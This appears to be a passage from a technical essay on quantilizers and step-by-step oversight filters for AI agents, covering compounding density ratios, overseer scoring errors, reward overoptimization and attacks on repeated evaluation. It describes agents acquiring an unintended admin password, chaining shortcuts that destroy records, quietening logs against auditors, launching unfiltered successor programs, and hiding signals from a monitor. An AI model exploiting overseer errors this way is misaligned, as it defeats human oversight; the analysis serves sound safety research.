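A single filter on complete runs would give exactly this distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the density ratio can be at most 2 at every step and still reach $2^T$ over a run of $T$ steps, so filtering each step can take exponentially less computation than filtering complete runs. Balasundaram and Rameshwar find a similar structure when scores add up over dependent steps. The optimal rule weights each option by its own score and by a look-ahead factor, which sums over everything that could follow.

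Mild filters that score each choice by its long-run results can all favour the same distant goal. Suppose an agent can finish a migration overnight only if it obtains an administrator password that nobody meant to give it. Getting the password takes 20 particular choices, each of which looks harmless. Without filtering, the agent makes each choice half the time, so it gets the password about once in a million runs.

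If the overseer scores these steps on qualities unrelated to the password, such as tidy code, 20 top-half filters leave the agent's chance of getting the password at one in a million. If the overseer instead scores each proposal on whether the migration can still finish overnight, and forecasts this correctly, every filter accepts the choice that leads towards the password, and the agent gets it every time. The KL divergence is 13.9 nats in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

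A long-run score guides this well only if the forecasts are good, and computing $V$ exactly is usually intractable. Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors build up. In one example, a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a final test forbids c. Correct filtering leaves equal shares of a and b, but if the forecast overrates every text ending in a by 10%, the share of a rises to 52.4%. That is hard to notice in 100 letters, but over 10,000 letters the surplus is nearly five standard deviations. In another example, the forecast lags one step behind, so all candidates for the next step get the same score and the filter doesn't favor any of them.

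Errors do not build up in this way if the forecasts are exactly right for some other final test, because the filters then select accurately for passing that test. Rohatgi and colleagues also propose an algorithm that sometimes erases earlier steps, and they prove that it prevents many kinds of forecasting error from growing with length. This helps an overseer whose final test is sound, but it would also make the filters select more accurately for passing a flawed test.

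The result also depends on how the overseer sets the threshold for acceptance. In the normal example, suppose the overseer accepts any proposal that keeps the expected final total at 0 or above. After a few good steps, the expected total is far enough above 0 that nearly every proposal passes. The average total ends up at about 8, with roughly 6 nats of selection. If the overseer instead accepts only the better half of the forecasts at every step, the average total is 80 again, because the threshold rises with the expected total.

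Forecasts can come from the overseer's judgement or from observing what happens after a step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the overseer's judgement in training. It rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer expects it to be later, but ignores its observed later consequences. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them.

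In one of their tests, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Training on the overseer's judgement prevented this. The hidden signals came back when the researchers instead had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scored the rewriting step by the result.

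An overseer who filters steps by simulating their outcomes runs a similar risk, since a step can pass because of an effect that nobody understands. Judging steps by their foreseeable benefits prevents this, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that their agents still have an incentive to make an action look more promising than it is.

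## Whether the quantilizer's safety bound survives repetition

For a single decision, a quantilizer causes at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of the base distribution. Over $T$ decisions, that factor may stay at $1/q$ or grow to $(1/q)^T$, depending on how the harm comes about. For a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of actions, the two factors over 100 decisions are 10 and $10^{100}$.

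### Harms that add up

The argument for the smaller figure has three premises:

1. At every step, whatever the situation, selection makes no action more than $1/q$ times likelier.
2. The total harm is a sum of harms from single steps. None is negative, and each depends only on the situation at that step and the action the agent takes there.
3. The agent's earlier choices do not alter the situations it meets later.

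Write $x_t$ for the situation at step $t$, $y_t$ for the action and $c_t$ for the harm. By the third premise, $x_t$ has the same distribution with or without selection, so the one-step bound applies to each term of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_t c_t(x_t, y_t)\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{Q}[c_t(x_t,y_t)] \;\le\; \sum_t \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[c_t(x_t,y_t)] = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sum_t c_t(x_t, y_t)\Big].$$

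The factor applies once to each term, so if no term grows more than tenfold, neither does the sum. Jessica Taylor's original paper on quantilizers models this case as a series of independent games in which both scores and costs add up.

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 unrelated customer emails, and each unfiltered reply has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Without selection, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 1,000. A top-tenth quantilizer can raise the chance per reply to at most 1 in 100,000, and the chance over all the emails to at most 1 in 100.

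Those 1,000 filters add up to a KL divergence of 2,303 nats and can make a particular set of replies $10^{1000}$ times more likely. If the premises hold, expected harm still rises no more than tenfold, so a very large KL divergence can come with a small increase in harm.

A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, warns about an agent that quantilizes each day of stock trading separately, because correlations between the days can multiply into something worse. Correlation alone can't raise the expected harm if the total is just the sum of the individual harms. When one flaw in the score affects all 1,000 emails, the disasters arrive in clusters, but their expected number stays the same. Trading is risky because shares bought on Monday are still in the portfolio on Tuesday, so a month of moderate purchases of the same share could move the market even if no single day's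 purchase would.

### A harmful plan made of ordinary steps

In the database migration, suppose the overseer scores commands by how much time they save and keeps the top tenth. The agent can take a shortcut at each of six steps: turn off replication, put the only backup on the old server, skip the checksums, give its script permission to delete files, schedule an automatic clean-up of the old server, and move that clean-up ahead of the final verification. Any five of these do no lasting harm, but all six together destroy the customer records.

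If the base model takes each shortcut one time in ten, independently of the others, it takes all six once in a million runs. But if each shortcut is also the fastest option at its step, it makes up exactly the top tenth of proposals at that step, so the quantilizer takes all six every time. The disaster becomes a million times more likely even though no single action becomes more than ten times more likely.

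Either the second premise or the third fails, depending on how one assigns the harm. If the harm belongs to the combination of six shortcuts, it isn't a sum over steps, so the second premise fails. If all the harm is assigned to the last shortcut, taken in the situation that the first five create, the harms do add up, but the third premise fails because selection has made that situation 100,000 times more common.

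Without the two premises, the only general bound comes from multiplying the caps:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] \le \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T} \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[C],$$

where $C$ is the harm of the complete run. The six shortcuts reach this bound exactly, so nobody can improve it without assuming something more about the harm or the scores. It also stops being informative quite soon. Once $(1/q)^T$ exceeds one over the base probability of a disaster, the bound allows the disaster to happen every time.

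| Base probability of disaster per run | Steps until the bound is empty, top tenth | Top half | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 6 | 20 | 132 |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 30 | 197 |
| 1 in a trillion | 12 | 40 | 263 |

The disaster can remain unlikely even when the bound is empty. A filter can raise an action's probability from $p$ to at most $p/q$, capped at 1. With a top-half filter, each of the six shortcuts therefore occurs at most one time in five, and all six occur together at most 64 times in a million. That filter can make an action certain only if the base model already takes it at least half the time, as with the 20 choices that led to the administrator password. In general, a filter can make a whole plan certain only if every step has a probability of at least $q$. A milder filter has a larger $q$, so each step must be more common, and it takes a longer plan to turn an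 equally rare disaster into a certain one.

The scores also have to favour the shortcut at every step. If speed has nothing to do with one of the six shortcuts, the agent still takes that one a tenth of the time, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 10. The disaster can't happen if the overseer reliably rejects the shortcut at even one step. If only half the proposals for each shortcut score in the top tenth, the chance is 1 in 64, which is still about 16,000 times the base rate. The danger comes from a scoring error that favours the shortcut at every step, and a preference for speed could easily be one.

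The compounding also provides most of the usefulness. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, choosing among the top tenth of complete runs gives an average total of about 18, while choosing among the top tenth at each of the 100 steps gives about 175. An agent can't do what people hardly ever manage if it is restricted to likely sequences of actions.

### Sampling a whole plan one action at a time

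*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes a way to avoid Taylor's assumption that costs are independent. The developer defines the quantilizer over complete plans, then samples a plan one action at a time, drawing each action given the ones before it. Gillen expects this to look like quantilizing each action separately when two actions affect the cost independently, and like quantilizing over pairs when the cost depends on their combination.

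Charlie Steiner replied to Gillen that policies built from individually likely actions may be unlikely as a whole. Steiner accepted that a true factorization of the space of policies would avoid the problem, but suspected that such factorizations are rare.

The chain rule factorizes any distribution over sequences, so an agent can sample from the whole-run quantilizer one action at a time. It weights each action by the look-ahead factor from the previous section, $V(y_{1:t})/V(y_{1:t-1})$, where $V$ is now the chance that the run ends up in the top fraction $q$. The factors for any selected run multiply to exactly $1/q$.

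The six shortcuts show why this is safer. Suppose only they distinguish fast runs from slow ones. About 11% of unfiltered runs take two or more of them, so a quantilizer that selects those runs has a $q$ of about 0.11. Once the agent has taken two shortcuts, its run is sure to qualify, so the factor drops to 1 and the agent takes each remaining shortcut only a tenth of the time. It takes all six in about nine runs per million. A filter that evaluates one step at a time cannot detect that the run is already fast enough.

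Steiner's doubt is stronger when applied to computing the factors. An agent with only a rough forecast samples from a different distribution, and nobody has bounded that distribution's density ratio.

Gillen conceded that the final policy distribution might be hard to factorize, but thought the base distribution would be easy to factorize approximately, in many different ways. Gillen hoped to prove that some of these approximations keep the same $q$, or nearly the same, but had not yet worked on it. The fallback was rejection sampling, in which an approximate planner drafts plans and a second stage discards the ones the planner drafts too often. This is possible because the developer can easily compute the correct probability of any finished plan, which is $P_0(y)/q$ for a plan that qualifies.

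If the planner drafts $y$ with probability $g(y)$ and the correct probability is $P^*(y)$, the second stage keeps the draft with probability

$$\frac{P^*(y)}{M\,g(y)},$$

where $M$ is at least as large as the ratio $P^*(y)/g(y)$ for every plan. On average, the developer needs $M$ drafts for each plan kept.

This restores the guarantee. For example, a planner might draft the run with all six shortcuts half the time and draft from the base model the other half. The second stage keeps the six-shortcut draft about one time in a million, and the kept plans have exactly the target distribution. But it takes about 18 drafts per kept plan, compared with about nine when drafting from the base model alone. The planner saves work only if its drafts already resemble the target distribution. If it always drafted the six-shortcut run, rejection could not correct the distribution, because the other acceptable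 plans would never come up.

The second stage also has to check a complete plan before the agent acts on any of it, because rejecting a run doesn't restore records that are already gone. This works if the agent can plan the migration in advance, but not if it must run one command to find out what the next should be.

### Limiting visits to states

Another approach compares where the agent ends up, without multiplying density ratios at each step. It uses a finite Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states. In each state $s$, the agent collects a reward $R(s)$ and chooses an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

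Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, and let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less if the developer discounts the future. The hidden harm is a penalty $c(s) \ge 0$ on states. Nobody knows the penalty, except that it averages at most 1 under the base policy. The "quantilal" policy does best against the worst penalty that fits this description:

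$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\substack{c \ge 0 \\ \mathbb{E}_{Z_{\pi_0}}[c] \le 1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}\big[R(s) - \eta\, c(s)\big].$$

The number $\eta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward.

The inner minimum has a simple solution. Imagine an opponent who chooses the penalty after seeing the policy. The opponent does most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state whose share of visits has grown by the largest factor. If that state is $s^*$, the largest penalty allowed is $1/Z_{\pi_0}(s^*)$, and the policy pays it for a share $Z_\pi(s^*)$ of the time. The problem therefore reduces to

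$$\max_\pi \left( \mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_{\pi_0}(s)} \right).$$

The second term is also a maximum density ratio, but it compares how often the policy and the base policy visit each state. The ratio is infinite if the policy ever enters a state that the base policy never enters.

The quantilal policy must do at least as well on the whole expression as the base policy, which has a ratio of exactly 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the quantilal policy's ratio is therefore at most $1 + 1/\eta$, however many steps the agent takes. For $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is 101.

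This handles both of the earlier examples. In the 1,000 emails, a top-tenth quantilizer makes no combination of email and reply more than ten times as frequent, so the ratio is at most 10 regardless of the number of emails. In the migration, the state where the records are gone becomes a million times as frequent if the agent takes all six shortcuts every time. At $\eta = 0.01$, the penalty is 10,000 units, while the agent can gain at most 1 in reward.

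There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time, and with the usual geometric discounting, there is one that depends only on the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize. There is no longer a simple recipe such as sampling from the top fraction, because the agent has to pass through some states to reach others. Linear programming still finds the optimal value in time polynomial in the size of the model, and an exact quantilal policy can also be computed in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting.

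The weak point is the assumption that harm depends only on the current state. If the state lists which records the agent has copied but not where the backup is, two runs can be in the same state even though only one is about to lose everything. Any penalty on that state applies equally to both. The developer can add the missing facts to the state, but six yes-or-no facts multiply the number of states by 64, and a hundred multiply it by about $10^{30}$. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is then of little use.

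Adding detail to the state also changes what the ratio measures. If the state records the agent's entire history, each state corresponds to one partial run, and limiting visits amounts to limiting the density ratio of the whole run. If it records only the present step and steps do not affect one another, the method gives the fixed $1/q$ factor of the independent games. Real tasks lie between these cases, and the developer must judge which past facts matter for harm without knowing what the harm is. The method also requires the developer to know the transition probabilities and the agent to observe its state, and these requirements are hard to meet when the agent is a language model working on a live server.

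### Randomizing once instead of at every step

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) avoid the compounding by having the agent make only one random choice. They study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. An ordinary reward-maximizer would stay in the shower.

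Their quantilising agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. Suppose that at most $m$ of the $N$ states have corrupt rewards, that $K$ states reach the threshold, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case the corrupt states are all among the $K$ and are truly worth nothing, so the agent's long-run true reward per step averages at least

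$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{K}\right).$$

If high rewards are plentiful, meaning that for every reward threshold $\delta$ at least a share $1 - \delta$ of states reach it, the best choice is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$. The agent then loses at most $1 - (1 - \sqrt{m/N})^2$ per step compared with an agent that knew the true rewards. With 0.1% of states corrupt, that loss is at most about 0.06, while a reward-maximizer can lose nearly everything under the same conditions.

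Randomness at every step doesn't give this protection. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a good state and every other action leads to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Agents that occasionally act at random, or that only slightly favour better-looking actions, spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states and ends up in the good one half the time.

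In most tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one state. Sampling at random from all policies with high observed reward fails if a single corrupt state supplies the reward for most of them. The researchers' general version therefore gives each policy its own set of rewarding states, with no overlap between the sets. The agent draws a state at random from these sets and follows the policy whose set contains it. The guarantee weakens when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states. The researchers describe the procedure as unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every stationary policy.

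They tried the simpler agent on a 25-tile grid. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. Q-learning, a standard method for maximizing reward, settled on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from picking one of the five high-reward tiles at random.

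With one goal tile, a fair draw would average 0.45, but the agents averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, since empty tiles are worth only 0.1. The differences presumably come from how the agents explored or estimated rewards, not from the selection rule.

The base distribution in this work is uniform over states rather than drawn from human behaviour. It protects the agent if corrupt states are rare among the states it could reach. The agent also has to visit every state before it chooses, which is harmless only if no state is a trap. An agent that explored a company's servers this way would at some point delete the database to observe the reward.

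### Quantilizing whole episodes in practice

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, also selecting once per episode. People played each task, and Carey ranked the recorded episodes by a proxy score. A neural network then learned to imitate the top fraction by predicting the player's action from the current state.

| Task | Human episodes | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
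| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish in fewer steps |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance travelled |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

Agents trained on the proxy with reinforcement learning exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers got higher true scores than these agents in every task.

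The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the human episodes. In Hopper, the quantilizer that imitated only the top 1% did substantially better than plain imitation, while the milder ones hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because it was the only task where the hidden part of the score could never be positive. Carey says quantilizers could fail because they have only a sample of human episodes and because the network only approximates the selected ones. The sample can be very small, since the top 1% of 380 pinball episodes is about four.

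The Hopper agent wasn't strictly a quantilizer either. The network predicted the probability that players would push each joint one way, push it the other way or leave it alone, and the agent applied the average push. If players pushed forward half the time and backward half the time, the agent would do nothing, even though no player did that. Under Carey's own theory, the bound doesn't cover an agent that takes actions outside the human distribution, so it doesn't apply to the method that produced the best result in the experiments.

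In principle, imitating the top 1% of episodes can make a complete episode at most 100 times more likely. Filtering every action to its top 1% could multiply the episode's probability by up to 100 at each step, but Carey's experiments did not include this.

### Successors that do not quantilize

A quantilizer's rule applies only to its own choices, not to those of any agent it builds. If a quantilizer can write and launch another program to finish the task, it has no special reason to make that program a quantilizer. A maximizer would probably get a higher score, so launching one will tend to fall in the top fraction of actions whenever the base distribution includes it.

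The one-step bound still covers this for a single decision, because the hidden cost of an action includes everything a successor later does.

Over many steps, though, an agent can build a successor out of actions that are each ordinary. Engineers often write scripts that try thousands of settings and keep the fastest. An engineer might give such a script more settings to try, then let it apply the winner, then let it edit its own search. If each of six such steps has a one-in-ten base probability and all of them score well, the arithmetic is the same as for the six shortcuts. The resulting successor chooses its actions without any filter, so nothing bounds the density ratio of its behaviour.

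Gillen accepts that quantilizers may build maximizers as successors, and tentatively suggests penalizing policies that gain much more power than the quantilizer should have. A commenter on the post replied that quantilizing agents can be stable in this respect, citing work by Alex Appel that was unpublished at the time.

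## When more selection makes the true outcome worse

If the overseer's score were perfect, repeated filtering would only bring the agent closer to what people want. Selection does harm through errors in the score. Whether 100 filters do more harm than one depends on how those errors are distributed. Write the score of a proposal as

$$s(y) = v(y) + \epsilon(y),$$

where $v$ is the proposal's true value and $\epsilon$ is the overseer's error. The script that silently drops malformed records has a low $v$ and a large positive $\epsilon$.

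### Ordinary noise

Suppose $v$ and $\epsilon$ are independent at every step, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overseer sees only their sum, the score, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. A top-half filter therefore raises the average score by $\sqrt{2} \times 0.798 \approx 1.13$. Because the two parts vary equally, each contributes half of the increase. Over the 100 steps of the migration, true value and error each rise by about 56. The overseer overestimates the improvement by a factor of two, but the run is still far better than an unfiltered one.

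Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[v] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)}.$$

If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, only a tenth of the increase in score is an increase in true value. The 100 filters then raise true value by about 25 and error by about 227. Noise of this kind reduces the benefit of selection, but even with an overseer this poor, filtering improves the outcome, and stricter filtering improves it more.

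More selection can make the true outcome worse when the true value and the error in the score are negatively correlated. In the normal model, if the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value and their correlation is below $-0.5$, higher scores mean lower true value on average, so even the first filter does harm. This could happen if whatever fools the overseer also tends to ruin the work.

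### How much error a KL divergence allows

When errors have light tails, the KL divergence limits how much of them selection can exploit. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if its extreme values are, roughly speaking, no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a quantity like this, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the bound

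$$\mathbb{E}_P[\epsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\epsilon] \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)}.$$

Mroueh states it for rewards, but it applies equally to the error in a reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have a short proof. Take an error that averages zero under the base distribution, and write $D$ for the divergence. For any $t > 0$, a standard inequality gives

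$$\mathbb{E}_P[t\epsilon] \le D + \ln \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{t\epsilon}\big] \le D + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ leaves $D/t + t\sigma^2/2$ on the right. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. The idea comes from statistics, where *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) bounds the bias that arises when analysts look at their data before choosing which result to report.

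In the migration, the total error of a run has a standard deviation of 10 and the filters apply 69.3 nats of selection, so the bound is about 118. The actual figure is 56, a little under half the bound. The bound allows an average error of up to 1.18 standard deviations per step, however long the task is.

If the overseer applies the same 69.3 nats to a single command, the bound allows an error of 11.8 standard deviations on that command. If the overseer keeps the better half of the proposals for one command 100 times over, the survivors' scores average 11.6 standard deviations above the mean, and their true value and error each average 8.2 of their own standard deviations above the mean. In the normal model this is still an improvement, because the true value rises. But nobody can check an overseer on proposals that rare, and scores that look normal over the range people have checked may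 be distributed quite differently that far out.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when the error has such a tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one. One of their models accepts any output whose score is above a threshold, which they describe as a possible model of a satisficing agent. They prove that, as the threshold rises, the average true value of accepted outputs falls back to the base average. This happens because a very high score requires either extreme quality or an extreme error, and the extreme error is far more common. If instead the error is independent of true value and its tail falls off fast enough, the average true value grows without limit, provided true value has no upper limit.

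A simplified case shows the reversal. True value is normally distributed, as before, and the error is zero except in one proposal in 1,000. That proposal triggers a scoring-tool bug that adds between 100 and 1,000 points regardless of quality. The overseer takes the proposals for one command and repeatedly keeps the higher-scoring half.

| Rounds on the same command | Average true value | Survivors that trigger the bug |
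|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.64 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 2.19 | 3.2% |
| 7 | 2.43 | 13% |
| 9 | 1.65 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The first seven rounds improve the true outcome, and the next three undo all of that improvement. An error capped at 1,000 points is not strictly heavy-tailed, and neither is any error over a finite set of outputs. However, Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well.

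Now suppose the overseer applies the ten halvings to ten different commands. The KL divergence is still 6.93 nats. True value rises by 0.80 at each command, or 8.0 in total, and the chance that the bug affects any of the ten is about 2%. With a fixed $q$ at separate steps, an error can become at most $1/q$ times likelier at each step, so selection doesn't push any single decision into its extreme tail. Repeatedly filtering the same output against a rising bar has no such limit.

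The protection comes from the cap on the density ratio; a small KL divergence is not enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base distribution. For example, suppose one output in $10^{18}$ carries an error of a million points. A policy that produces such an output once in 100,000 times, and otherwise copies the base distribution, raises the average error by 10 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A top-half filter can't do this because it at most doubles any output's probability, so it at most doubles the average size of the positive errors, however heavy the tail.

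*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual KL penalty in training with one based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large density ratios. It proves that this penalty limits inflated rewards in cases where a KL limit fails. A quantilizer caps the largest density ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio is the strictest Rényi divergence. The paper also shows that in best-of-$n$ selection, the highest score grows at most like $\sqrt{\ln n}$ with normal-like tails but can grow like $(\ln n)^2$ with a sufficiently heavy tail. At $n = 1{,}000$, these expressions are about 2.6 and 48.

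A fixed bar can lose this protection at a hard step. If an honest command has to be four standard deviations better than usual to pass, about 3 in 100,000 proposals are good enough, while 100 in 100,000 pass because of the bug. About 97% of the commands accepted at that step then exploit the bug.

Whether real scoring models have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score answers by predicted human preference. On text from a chat model, the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that would fool one of the models, and found only small gains for a very large amount of optimization. Using the best such sequence 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of optimization and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

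Strict selection can still fail when errors have light tails if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the overseer judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but is unreliable about middling ones, within one standard deviation of average. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Almost all the outputs that pass a strict enough threshold are still middling ones with lucky scores, because these are more common than outputs good enough to pass on merit. The average true value of accepted outputs therefore ends up no more than one standard deviation above the mean, however strict the filter.

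### Errors in the run as a whole

Separate filters protect each decision from its most extreme options, but they don't protect the whole run from errors that exist only in a combination of steps. The six shortcuts that together destroyed the customer records were an error of this kind. Such an error can also arise without a particular plan, as steps accumulate.

Suppose the overseer slightly prefers commands that write little to the log, and $\epsilon$ measures how quiet a command is. One quiet command does no harm. But if the sum of $\epsilon$ over a run exceeds 40, the log contains too little for engineers to find out later which records changed. An unfiltered run exceeds 40 about once in 32,000 attempts. Filtered runs average 56, and about 98% of them exceed 40, even though each step's command is on average only about half a standard deviation quieter than usual.

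The $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ bound covers this case, since it allowed a total error of up to 118, but it doesn't show whether a total of 56 is harmless. If each point of error does the same harm wherever it falls, the loss is proportional to the number of steps and smaller than the gain in true value. If harm begins only past some total, a long enough series of mild filters will reach that total.

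### Measured overoptimization

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements of overoptimization in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true value. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Then they picked the best of $n$ answers according to a small model and scored the winners with the large one. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in true score followed

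$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves turned down later.

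Independent normal noise can't produce a downturn, so Gao and colleagues attributed most of it to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length even after longer answers stopped being better. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depend on true value, because the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

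This curve describes selection on single answers, whereas the migration spreads its 69 nats over 100 decisions, so looking up 69 nats on the curve doesn't show that the run must be a disaster. Gao and colleagues also warn against comparing KL divergences across methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the true score and to start lowering it.

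The peak also depends on how much the overseer has learned. Aouad and colleagues model a proxy built from $M$ pairwise comparisons between answers whose true values are independent and normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the gain in true value is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

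Once $K$ passes the logarithm, the data no longer support further selection, which risks exploiting errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the logarithm by at most 0.69 nats, enough to support about one more top-half filter on the same decision. Collecting more data is therefore an inefficient way to try to make repeated filtering safe.

Experiments tested how the best true gain depends on the number of training comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the best true gain closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

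Softer selection can help when the overseer is poor. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares best-of-$n$ with a version that picks among the $n$ candidates at random, favouring higher scores. With a weak reward model, best-of-$n$ produced more harmful answers at large $n$, and the random version reduced the damage. The paper's bound for best-of-$n$ depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer, while its bound for the random version depends on a weighted average of the errors. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found a similar failure at large $n$ and designed a sampling rule that does not get worse with more samples. This rule penalizes the average density ratio, which a top-half filter holds at 2 for each decision.

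Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed, flawed objective tends to cause catastrophe. Under the conditions they assume, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. A single filter that keeps the top half is presumably safe too, but a hundred of them may not be if they all favour the same distant outcome.

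### What a proposer can learn from verdicts

So far in the model, each new proposal has been drawn without regard to earlier rejections. A proposer that remembers the verdicts can use them to find the overseer's errors. Each verdict reveals at most one bit, and less if it is predictable. If the overseer accepts 90% of proposals, for example, a verdict reveals about 0.47 bits. The migration involves about 200 verdicts, so the proposer learns at most about 200 bits about the overseer, which is enough to do some damage.

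Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants submit predictions repeatedly and the organizer scores them all on one hidden test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker repeatedly submits random answers to the test set's $n$ yes-or-no questions, keeps every submission that gets at least half of them right, and combines the kept submissions by majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. After $k$ submissions, the combined entry beats chance on the test set by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, but it does no better than chance on new questions.

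The attacker only needs to know whether each submission got at least half the answers right, which a top-half filter reveals. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 verdicts, the combined entry would get about 61% of the test right. If the attacker had instead fixed all 1,000 submissions in advance, there would be at least a 95% chance that every one scored within four percentage points of its true accuracy. Resampling from an unchanging model is much safer because it is like fixing the submissions in advance.

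Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. After $k$ submissions, the error in the best announced score is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" proves that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ for $k$ submissions scored on $n$ questions. With 4,000 questions, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the Ladder's error bound by only 13%. An error that grew like $\sqrt{k}$ would become about 32 times as large, unless it reached its maximum first.

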